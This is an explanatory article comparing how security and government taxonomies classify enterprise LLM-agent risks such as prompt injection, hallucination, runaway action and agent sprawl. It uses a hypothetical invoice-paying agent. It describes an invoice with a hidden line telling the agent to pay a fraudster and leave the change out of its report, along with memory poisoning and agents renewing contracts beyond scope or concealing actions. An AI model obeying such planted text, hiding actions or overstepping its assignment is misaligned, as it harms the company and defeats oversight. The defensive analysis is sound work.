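# Prompt injection and hallucination in enterprise AI agents: how risk taxonomies classify them

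## What can go wrong when a company deploys an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to pursue a goal with little human input at each step. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. Companies use these tools to connect agents to their business systems, so a mistaken output can move money or change a record before anyone reads it.

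Security bodies, governments, vendors and academics have published taxonomies that sort the risks of LLM agents into named categories. The publishers include OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers, and NIST, the US standards institute. The taxonomies differ in what they count as a separate risk, especially for prompt injection, hallucination, harmful action that no attacker caused, and the uncontrolled spread of agents through an organisation.

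Agents are already common in some industries. About 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. About 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to Financial Times figures relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Finance is probably well ahead of the average business. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models at all.

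The use of AI agents has grown fast. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from millions of users to hundreds of models. Responses that ended in a tool call made up 8.5% of all tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. Agents' share of requests must be smaller, because each agent request uses more tokens on average. In a sample from mid-2026, the average was about 48,000 tokens for an agent request and about 9,500 for requests that were neither agent nor coding tasks. OpenRouter's users also include hobbyists as well as companies.

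### The agent loop

The model itself only ever produces text. A layer of ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. **Goal.** Someone at the company sets a task in plain language, for example to pay approved supplier invoices by their due date.
2. **Context.** The harness assembles the text that the model will receive: the company's standing instructions, the goal, a description of each available tool, and a record of the steps so far.
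3. **Model output.** The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs.
4. **Tool call.** The harness runs the function, using whatever credentials the company has given the agent.
5. **Result.** The harness adds the function's result to the context and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call, or when the agent reaches any limit set on steps, time or cost. Some agents also keep a memory between runs, so text from one run can be in the context of a later one.

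In step 2, the company's instructions, a stranger's email and the output of a database query all reach the model as parts of one long text. Developers train models to give some parts priority over others, which lowers the risk of confusion but does not remove it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do.

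A chatbot also turns context into text, but a person decides what to do with that text. A clerk who asks a chatbot which invoices are due reads the answer, may notice an unfamiliar supplier, and then decides what to pay. A wrong answer does no harm until the clerk acts on it. With an agent, the wrong output can itself be the payment instruction, and the result goes back into the context, where the model bases its next step on it. A company can require a person to approve certain actions, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the agent for.

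Conventional payment software also acts without a person reading each step, but it responds differently from an agent when something falls outside its assigned work. OpenAI illustrates this with an invoice workflow in which a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that invoices cannot go out without the subscription and try to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its permissions, even though nobody assigned it to sign contracts.

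### Four failures of an accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has tools to read the mailbox where invoices arrive, look up purchase orders and past payments in the ledger, and schedule bank payments. Payments under £10,000 need no human approval. On a normal day, a timber supplier emails an invoice for £4,200 that quotes a purchase-order number. The agent reads the email, finds an order for the same amount in the ledger, schedules the payment and writes a line in its daily report. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) mentions a real firm in the New York Fed's region that uses AI for accounts payable and receivable, though with a human overseeing it.

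Suppose next that a fraudster sends a PDF invoice in the timber supplier's name. The fraudster has added a line in white type on a white background to tell the agent that the supplier has changed banks, and that it should pay the new account today and leave the change out of its report. A clerk would not see the line, but the software that extracts text from the PDF passes it to the model with the rest of the text. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, in which text makes a model act against the intent of its developer or user. It is *indirect* prompt injection because the text came from content the agent was reading rather than from the person instructing it. The fraudster has no access to the payment system but can exploit the agent's. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term that OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) applies to agents with more privileges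 than the person who tricks them.

Hallucination is model output that states as fact something false, or something that its sources or the state of the system it works on do not support. It can cause errors even when no fraudster is involved. For example, a hinge supplier sends a genuine invoice but forgets the purchase-order number. The payment tool requires one, so the model enters a number in the right format that appears in no email or ledger entry. The hallucination here is a value in a form, whereas in a chatbot it is usually a sentence. The consequences depend on the software around the model. If the payment tool checks the number against the ledger, it rejects the call and the company loses a few seconds. If the field accepts any text, the payment goes through and the books now contain an order that never existed. An invented number could also match a real order from another supplier.

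In the third case, the bank's system accepts a £4,200 payment but responds too slowly, so the tool returns a timeout error. The agent treats the payment as failed and schedules it again. This keeps happening until the bank's system recovers, by which time the timber supplier has received £4,200 eleven times. This is runaway action, in which an agent does something harmful, out of scope or endlessly repeated without an attacker causing it. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example also belongs here, although it involves no repetition.

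The last failure began months earlier, when a contractor set up a second copy of the agent to try out a new model and gave it its own credentials for the ledger and the bank. The contractor left when the trial ended, nobody switched the copy off, and nobody now at the company knows it exists. This is an example of agent sprawl, in which agents multiply across an organisation faster than it can list them, assign them owners or control their access. If a manager finds the copy, stopping it may not be enough. OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task might not invalidate an access token the agent has already passed to another service, so the company has to revoke the credentials separately.

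Of the four terms, "prompt injection" and "hallucination" have fairly settled meanings, though people disagree about borderline cases. "Runaway action" and "sprawl" are looser. Runaway action covers behaviours that other writers separate. OpenAI, for example, puts repeated actions and spreading errors under "runaway or cascading execution", but has another heading for tool misuse and excessive agency, where the subscription renewal would fit better. Sprawl has no set threshold, so three agents that nobody remembers may be a bad case of it even though forty with named owners may not count as sprawl at all.

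### Cause, mechanism and consequence

Each of the four failures has a cause, a mechanism that turns the cause into a wrong action, and a consequence for the company.

| Risk | Cause | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A fraudster's hidden line in an invoice | The model treats text it was meant to read as an instruction | £4,200 goes to the fraudster |
| Hallucination | A missing purchase-order number and a field that needs one | The model produces a plausible number with nothing behind it | The ledger contains a false record |
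| Runaway action | A slow bank and a misleading error message | The agent retries without checking whether the payment went through | The supplier receives the money eleven times |
| Agent sprawl | A trial that ended with no one responsible for closing it | Credentials stay valid for an agent that nobody watches | None yet; later, theft or unexplained payments |

The names of these risks refer to different kinds of things. "Prompt injection" describes a cause and a mechanism but not a consequence, which could be a leaked customer list or something else. "Hallucination" describes a kind of output, whatever its cause or consequence. "Runaway action" describes behaviour with any cause other than an attacker. "Sprawl" describes a condition of the organisation that can last for years before it does any damage.

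This matters for classification because any of the four causes can produce the same consequence. Suppose the furniture maker has paid an invoice twice. An email may have contained a planted line claiming that the first payment had bounced. The model may have stated that no earlier payment existed without checking the ledger. The bank's system may have timed out. Or the forgotten copy may have worked through the same mailbox as the official agent, with both doing their job correctly. An auditor with only the ledger would see the same two entries in each case. These incidents fall into four categories in a taxonomy based on causes, but only one in a taxonomy based on consequences.

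Classifying failures by cause and classifying them by harm are both useful. A company needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat, because screening emails for planted text does nothing about a slow bank. It can often limit losses without knowing the cause, since a payment system that refuses to pay the same invoice twice would stop all four versions. Lists that mix causes with harms are harder to use. OpenAI's table of failures to test for, which the company calls illustrative, has separate rows for prompt injection and sensitive-data disclosure, although prompt injection is a common cause of disclosure. The table has no row for hallucination, so a tester using it would have to file the invented purchase-order number under whatever harm it caused.

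### With and without an attacker

Adversarial failures are those that someone causes on purpose. The planted line in the invoice is one, while the invented number and the repeated payment are not. This distinction affects how far a company can rely on test results. Suppose the agent misreads an unusual layout that honest suppliers use in one of every 10,000 invoices. The company can estimate the error's yearly cost and may decide to accept it. But a fraudster who discovers the layout will send it repeatedly, so the estimate will no longer hold.

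Attackers also adapt to controls. Once they learn that payments under £10,000 need no approval, they will submit invoices for £9,900. An agent's own mistakes are not designed to stay under the limit, so the limit catches a larger share of them than of the fraudulent invoices.

The distinction between error and attack is not always clear. A supplier may write in good faith, expecting a human clerk to read it, "please disregard earlier instructions and pay this invoice only". If that sentence leads the agent to ignore the company's rules, it fits the definition of prompt injection even though there is no attacker. Agent sprawl can lead to both errors and attacks, because a forgotten copy of an agent can make mistakes on its own and a thief can steal its credentials. For people who design controls, the cause can matter less than limiting the damage, and OpenAI tells security teams to ask what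 independent boundary would hold if the agent were "mistaken or manipulated". An investigator, or an insurer whose policy covers crime but not error, still has to know whether the cause was an error or an attack.

### One agent or a fleet

The furniture maker can test its official agent for the first three failures by sending planted invoices, leaving out order numbers and making the bank's test system time out. But no test of that agent will reveal the second copy. Sprawl involves all the agents a company runs, so the company needs an inventory to find it. OpenAI advises companies to record each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

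Rare faults become routine when a company runs many agents. The Bank of England, which has 5,800 employees, runs 2,000 agents of its own and expects to have 5,000, its chief technology officer said, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. If each of 2,000 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful error in a given month, their owner should expect two errors a month, even though each agent might pass its own review.

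In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, whereas the agents in a fleet may be unrelated. If a reporting agent drew its figures from the furniture maker's ledger, it would repeat the invented purchase order as a fact, and readers of its reports would have no email to check it against.

Unconnected agents can fail together when they depend on the same model or supplier. In the UK survey, as 凤凰网 reports, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. Most firms (81%) relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore cause the same error in many companies on the same day, and each company would see only the errors in its own systems.

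## What are the main taxonomies, and how does each sort risks?

No single body decides what counts as a risk of AI agents. Companies can choose from at least ten taxonomies, which were written for different readers and so list different things, such as vulnerabilities, techniques or harms. In a warehouse burglary, the unlocked window is a vulnerability, climbing through it is a technique and the missing stock is a harm. A locksmith would want a list of vulnerabilities, while an insurer would care more about harms.

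Taxonomies also differ in their axes, the criteria they use to sort risks. Microsoft's taxonomy, for example, separates failures that are new to agents from those already familiar from other AI systems. Some lists only rank their items by priority.

### OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications

OWASP, known for ranking security flaws in web applications, released a similar Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023. The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, is for developers, software architects and security managers (OWASP, 2026). According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it keeps all ten categories from the 2025 edition it replaces, but reorders eight and renames one. The definitions below mostly follow Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and an article that SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP.

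| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Damaging actions by a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
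| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Tampered or unsafe models, training data and add-ons from third parties |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corruption of the data or training that shapes a model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent |
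| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable store from which an application retrieves documents |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software accepting the model's output without checking it |

The OWASP LLM Top 10 sorts risks only by rank. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incident records for the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to last even though OWASP widened the category to include, for example, programs that automatically fetch any link in a model's output. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything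 above it had become more urgent.

The unit of classification is harder to pin down because OWASP's list mixes different kinds of entries. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines its category as a vulnerability, which exists "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". An application has it as soon as someone gives the model too much power, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and data poisoning is usually an attack. Developers can still use the list because each entry has its own attack scenarios and remedies. The mixture makes incidents harder to count, though, since a single event can involve a vulnerability, an attack and an outcome from the same list.

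OWASP has also broadened some existing categories. Data and model poisoning now includes sabotage during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. The category formerly called system prompt leakage covered only an application's standing instructions to the model, but under its new name it also covers retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions. A company that compares its 2025 and 2026 audits therefore has to check the definitions as well as the ranks. An appendix matches the ten categories to nine outside frameworks for companies that also use other schemes.

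### When a model is a component and when it is an actor

The 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 covers only the risks of a model as a component inside an application. A separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers the model as an actor. Invicti describes an actor as a model that can call tools, retain memory between sessions, and take actions that can affect other systems.

Suppose the furniture maker adds a button to its mail program for summarising long emails. The model behind the button is a component, because it only returns text for a person to read. The accounts-payable agent is an actor, because it schedules payments. Both could run on the same model from the same supplier, so the distinction between component and actor depends on how a model is used.

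Some systems are harder to classify. A customer-service chatbot, for example, may be able to look up orders but not change them. It has a tool, but it may have no memory between sessions and almost no power over other systems. The three features alone do not settle whether a system with only one of them counts as an actor.

Commentators also disagree about which list a company with an agent should use. Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, takes the boundary between the lists to mean that the company should move to the agentic one. Invicti reports that it should use both lists together, as does Cyber Security News in *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. Using both fits OWASP's choices better. An agent still contains a model that can leak data or retrieve a poisoned document, and the LLM Top 10 covers these risks. That list also retains excessive agency, which would make little sense for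 a model with no power to act. OWASP handles the overlap by cross-referencing the agentic list in the entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption.

For systems that are hard to classify, Mend.io suggests sorting them by what they can do before choosing a list. A company using them would ask whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. Its security team would then have a usable description of the chatbot, whichever list applies.

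### OWASP's threats to agents

OWASP had been working on agents for more than a year before it drew this boundary. It released *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025 and version 1.1 that December. The document divides risks into 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. Memory poisoning (T1), for example, means planting false information in an agent's memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule in the memory of an AI travel agent until the agent treats charter flights as free and books them without payment.

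The OWASP document is for people who build and defend agents. It uses threat modelling, in which engineers examine a system from an attacker's point of view, ideally during development. Formal methods for this include STRIDE, which is long established for ordinary software, and MAESTRO, which extends STRIDE to agents by going through a system layer by layer. OWASP recommends that companies choose a method that suits them. Because a formal method can deter newcomers, its own document instead starts from a diagram of a typical agent, with its application code, model, tools and memory, and identifies the threats to each part.

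Readers then find the threats that concern them by following a decision path, a series of questions about the agent:

1. **Does the agent work out for itself the steps towards its goal?** If so, the reader should consider intent breaking and goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), and repudiation and untraceability (T8), which means that nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.
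2. **Does the agent rely on stored memory to make decisions?** If so, memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination attacks (T5) become relevant.

Later questions cover tools, authentication, human involvement and multi-agent systems. The taxonomy therefore sorts risks by the agent's capabilities and dependencies, which its builders know before anything goes wrong. This sequence would be less convenient for an accident investigator, who starts from the damage rather than the agent's design.

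The path may also rule out less than it seems to. OWASP's definition of memory includes short-term memory, such as the record of earlier steps in the current run. Any agent that works in a loop needs such a record, so hardly any agents can skip the second question.

OWASP meant to include only threats that agents introduce or change, and it leaves general weaknesses to its other lists. The document is not entirely consistent about this. In the text, OWASP says supply-chain risks need no new entry because the LLM Top 10 already covers them, but the table of threats ends with supply chain compromise as T17.

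Not all 17 threats need an attacker. Poor logging is enough for T8. T7 is less clear. In the table, OWASP describes it as agents developing harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", but in the decision path, as attackers exploiting prompt injection or an AI's tendency to get around constraints. A team that relied on the decision path alone could conclude that an agent with no hostile users was safe from T7.

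### OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025, together with version 1.1 of the threats document. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, present it as a shared language for security teams and a practical framework with remedies. Its reviewers included experts from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Alan Turing Institute. The leaders connect the categories to past incidents, and their announcement gives an example for six of the ten.

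| Code | Category | What happens | Case named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
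| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | An exploit of GitHub's tool connection |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Plain-language input leads to the running of harmful code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes behaviour long afterwards | An attack on Gemini's memory |
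| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and grows | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Replit, a coding agent |

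A single event can pass through several categories. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and finally people trusting the agent too much. Someone recording the event could file it under any of the four, depending on whether they cared most about how it started, how it spread or why nobody stopped it.

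The agentic Top 10 has a unifying design principle, "least agency", but no equivalent of the decision path. Least agency means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. For instance, the agent that pays the furniture maker's suppliers does not need the authority to negotiate new contracts. The principle extends least privilege, an older rule in computer security, from what a program may access to what it may decide. A company can apply it without knowing which of the ten risks it will face.

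### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published its taxonomy of failures in agentic systems in April 2025. It classifies failure modes, which are ways the system can go wrong, whether or not someone intended it. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, collected failures from its tests, then refined the list with other Microsoft teams and outside agent developers. Microsoft wrote the taxonomy for engineers who design agents, people who test them and risk managers.

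Microsoft sorts the failure modes along two axes:

- **Security or safety.** A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, as when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure affects responsible use and often harms users or society. An agent that gives some customers worse service than others, without instructions to do so, is an example.
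- **Novel or existing.** A novel failure has not appeared in generative AI systems without agents. Failures in the messages between agents belong here. An existing failure, such as bias, is familiar from other AI systems but more likely or more damaging in an agent.

The axes help companies assign work. A company can probably adapt its existing tests for bias, but it may need new ones for messages between agents. Failures that were new in April 2025 will become familiar once engineers have seen them often enough, but they will still count as novel under Microsoft's definition as long as they occur only in systems with agents.

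In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced version 2.0, which adds seven failure modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a third-party component contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task quietly redirect the agent's final goal.
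- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to the agent that hands out work, which does not check.
- **Computer use agent visual attack:** an image or screen that looks harmless to a person contains instructions for an agent that operates a graphical interface.
- **Session context contamination:** information that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
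- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, or a similar system of plugins.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** an agent reveals details of its tools or controls that make later attacks easier.

Microsoft says it revised the taxonomy partly because agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved from research into real use, and because security researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025. The first version was also largely a forecast, while the second draws on twelve months of tests against deployed agents. Those tests confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures nobody had expected.

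All seven additions describe an attack or something that helps an attacker, probably because the evidence came from a red team. A red team is paid to break into systems, so a year of its work will reveal many attacks but few of the mistakes agents make when nobody is attacking them. The safety half of the taxonomy may need evidence from a different source, such as customer complaints or logs of ordinary use.

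### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how hackers break into computer systems. ATLAS is the equivalent of ATT&CK for AI. It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations created in 2020. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the current version as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, with mitigations. Banks, security firms and technology companies have helped to expand it.

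A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, and a technique is a way to achieve it. In ATT&CK, for example, getting into a network is a tactic and sending a phishing email is one technique for it. Techniques can have more specific sub-techniques, such as those ATLAS lists under AI agent context poisoning, where one covers poisoning an agent's memory and another covers poisoning a single conversation thread.

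ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, using three levels defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in a research setting, *demonstrated* if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These levels don't measure severity. A feasible technique could be more damaging than a realized one, but a company that filtered the catalogue for realized techniques would not see it until someone reported a real attack that used it.

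MITRE ATLAS is growing so fast that any count of its entries soon goes out of date. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for November 2025, up from 15 tactics and 66 techniques a month earlier. MITRE added more techniques for attacking agents in February 2026 and now issues updates monthly. The catalogue's structure has changed less than its size. Every entry describes something an adversary does, so ATLAS is of little help with errors that no adversary caused, even expensive ones.

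NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, has the same limit. NIST published the latest edition in March 2025 to give researchers and standards-writers a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists four broad attacker goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and enabling misuse. This scheme is more systematic than ATLAS but less convenient for tracing an intrusion step by step.

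Cisco, which sells networking equipment and AI security products, tried to bring these approaches together in its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework of December 2025. Like ATLAS, the framework is nested, with 19 attacker objectives at the top and 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques below them. It covers harmful content as well as attacks on systems, from an AI system's development to its everyday use.

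Cisco criticises the OWASP lists because each covers only part of the problem and because their ten categories group together attacks that need quite different defences. OWASP's supply chain category supports the second criticism. It contains both tampered model files and poisoned training data, but checking a file for tampering is very different from auditing millions of documents.

The criticism that the lists are narrow is also largely correct, and OWASP conceded as much in August 2026 when it limited the LLM Top 10 to models as components. But the lists are short on purpose. A small development team can read ten entries before it releases a product, whereas Cisco's 152 techniques and sub-techniques better suit a specialist or software that labels attacks automatically. Cisco sells such software, so it has a commercial as well as a technical interest in fine distinctions. Its framework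 is also organized around attacker objectives, which makes it a better guide to attacks than to mistakes an agent makes on its own.

### The guidance from six government agencies

Governments have taken a broader view that includes risks that do not require an attacker. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses that build or use agents. It covers threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them and risks from their own behaviour.

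The agencies sort risks into five categories, according to where in the system or its management the problem arises:

- **Privilege risks** come from what an agent has permission to do. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the same access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action.
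- **Design and configuration risks** come from decisions about how to set the system up. If software checks an agent's permissions only when it starts, for example, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have expired.
- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable. The agencies include misunderstood goals, deception and unforeseen abilities, as well as deliberate manipulation by attackers.
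- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small fault in how agents divide up their work can make them hand tasks back and forth until the system runs out of resources.
- **Accountability risks** concern the difficulty of tracing an agent's decisions and establishing who must answer for them. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists them alongside the other four.

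These categories suit the way companies divide responsibility, since the people who manage access can handle privilege risks and the system's architects can handle structural ones. Real cases are harder to sort. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even for someone outside the IT group that should have this power. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but it could equally be a privilege risk, because narrower permissions would have prevented it.

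The guidance is also more cautious than the industry lists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. OWASP and Microsoft concentrate on making an agent safer once a company has decided to build it. The agencies also recommend handling these risks within a company's existing security programme rather than as a separate discipline, arguing that AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats.

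### Schemes that go beyond security

Unlike the similarly named NIST AI 100-2, NIST AI 600-1 applies the institute's general framework for managing AI risk to generative AI. Published in July 2024, it lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Information security is one, and others include privacy violations, environmental damage, intellectual property infringement and access to information about weapons.

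NIST lists 12 broad risks to people, organisations or society in alphabetical order, which avoids suggesting priority. It discusses how risks vary by the stage of a system's life, their scale, their source and how soon they appear, but does not sort the list by these differences. More than 200 suggested actions follow, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. This arrangement suits a compliance department that has to show it has considered everything. It is less useful for assessing a particular agent, partly because NIST wrote the document before companies used agents widely.

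The broadest scheme is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators released in August 2024. The first version contained 777 risks drawn from 43 published frameworks, and by the end of 2025 the repository had grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74. These figures count descriptions of risks, so a risk that many authors discuss appears many times.

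The researchers classify each description by cause, using three questions:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- **Intent:** was it an expected result of pursuing a goal, or was it unintentional?
- **Timing:** did it happen before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for descriptions that do not specify an answer. If a company accidentally includes customers' medical records in a model's training data, for example, the cause is classified as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. A second classification sorts the same descriptions by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include misinformation, discrimination, and privacy and security.

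The causal questions make the repository unusually good at separating accidents from attacks. The timing question is less useful to companies with agents, because most of the failures that concern them happen after deployment. The entity question can be difficult to answer. When an agent misuses permissions that a careless manager gave it, both the human and the AI contributed, and the person coding the risk has to decide which matters more. That decision depends on how the source described the risk, so two accounts of the same failure could receive different codes.

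### The ten schemes side by side

| Scheme | Unit | Axes | Attacker required? | One system or a whole organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) | Vulnerability, attack or outcome | Priority rank | No | One application |
| OWASP Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations v1.1 | Threat | The agent's capabilities and dependencies | Usually; T8 can arise without one, and OWASP describes T7 both ways | One system, including linked agents |
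| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Attack or malfunction | None beyond the numbered order | Not for every category | One system, including linked agents |
| Microsoft's failure modes (v2.0) | Failure mode | Safety or security; novel or existing | Not for safety failures | One system, with its effects on users and society |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Attacker's tactic; strength of evidence | Yes | An attack on an organisation's AI systems |
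| NIST AI 100-2 | Attack | System type; life stage; attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Yes | One model or system |
| Cisco's integrated framework | Attack technique or content harm | Attacker's objective | Mostly | One system and its supply chain |
| Six-agency guidance | Source of risk | Where in the system or its management the problem arises | No | Mainly one system, with advice for the organisation |
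| NIST AI 600-1 | Broad risk | None; alphabetical order | No | An organisation and society |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Published description of a risk | Entity, intent and timing; subject | No | Any level, up to society |

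## How do the taxonomies classify prompt injection?

Most of the ten schemes cover prompt injection, but under different headings. OWASP's list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS treat it as a technique, a way to make a model follow instructions in text it was only meant to read. Other lists classify it by what the attacker achieves, such as changing a goal or misusing a tool. Whether these headings describe different risks depends partly on why injection works.

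### One stream of text

When the furniture maker's agent opens an invoice, the model receives the invoice and the company's instructions as one text. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and it processes the fraudster's tokens in the same way as the company's. Nothing in that process forces it to treat the invoice as information rather than instructions.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers make a system vulnerable to prompt injection when they combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then rely on the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The December 2025 article is for security professionals, many of whom knew SQL injection from their work on websites and assumed that prompt injection was much the same.

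SQL injection is an attack on databases that goes back nearly 30 years. Suppose the furniture maker's website has a search box for its catalogue. In a badly written site, the program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the search term early, and then add a command of their own for the database to run. A parameterised query prevents this in three steps:

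1. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the search term will go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command and fixes it.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and the database puts it in the gap as a value.

Whatever the visitor types, the database can only search for it.

A language model has no equivalent of the second step, because it never fixes what the command is before the data arrives. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, and train a model to give the marked text less authority. David C describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction between commands and data to a technology that lacks one. They make the model less likely to obey the planted text, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for the database to do so. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

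The comparison with SQL also fails because an invoice has to affect what the agent does, since it contains the amount, the due date and the account to pay, whereas a search term never needs to affect which command the database runs. This problem has little to do with how models work. Even a model that never obeyed an instruction in an invoice could still accept a false statement in one, such as a claim that the supplier has changed banks, because honest suppliers do change banks and write to say so.

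David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts anyone will ever fully fix this one. On this view, a developer should assume that an attacker who controls what the model reads can use every tool the model can call. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a supplier's email could then register an invoice, as the supplier could, but could not change the account the company pays.

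### Where each scheme puts it

| Scheme | Where injection appears | What the heading describes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, prompt injection | The technique |
| MITRE ATLAS | Direct and indirect prompt injection | The technique |
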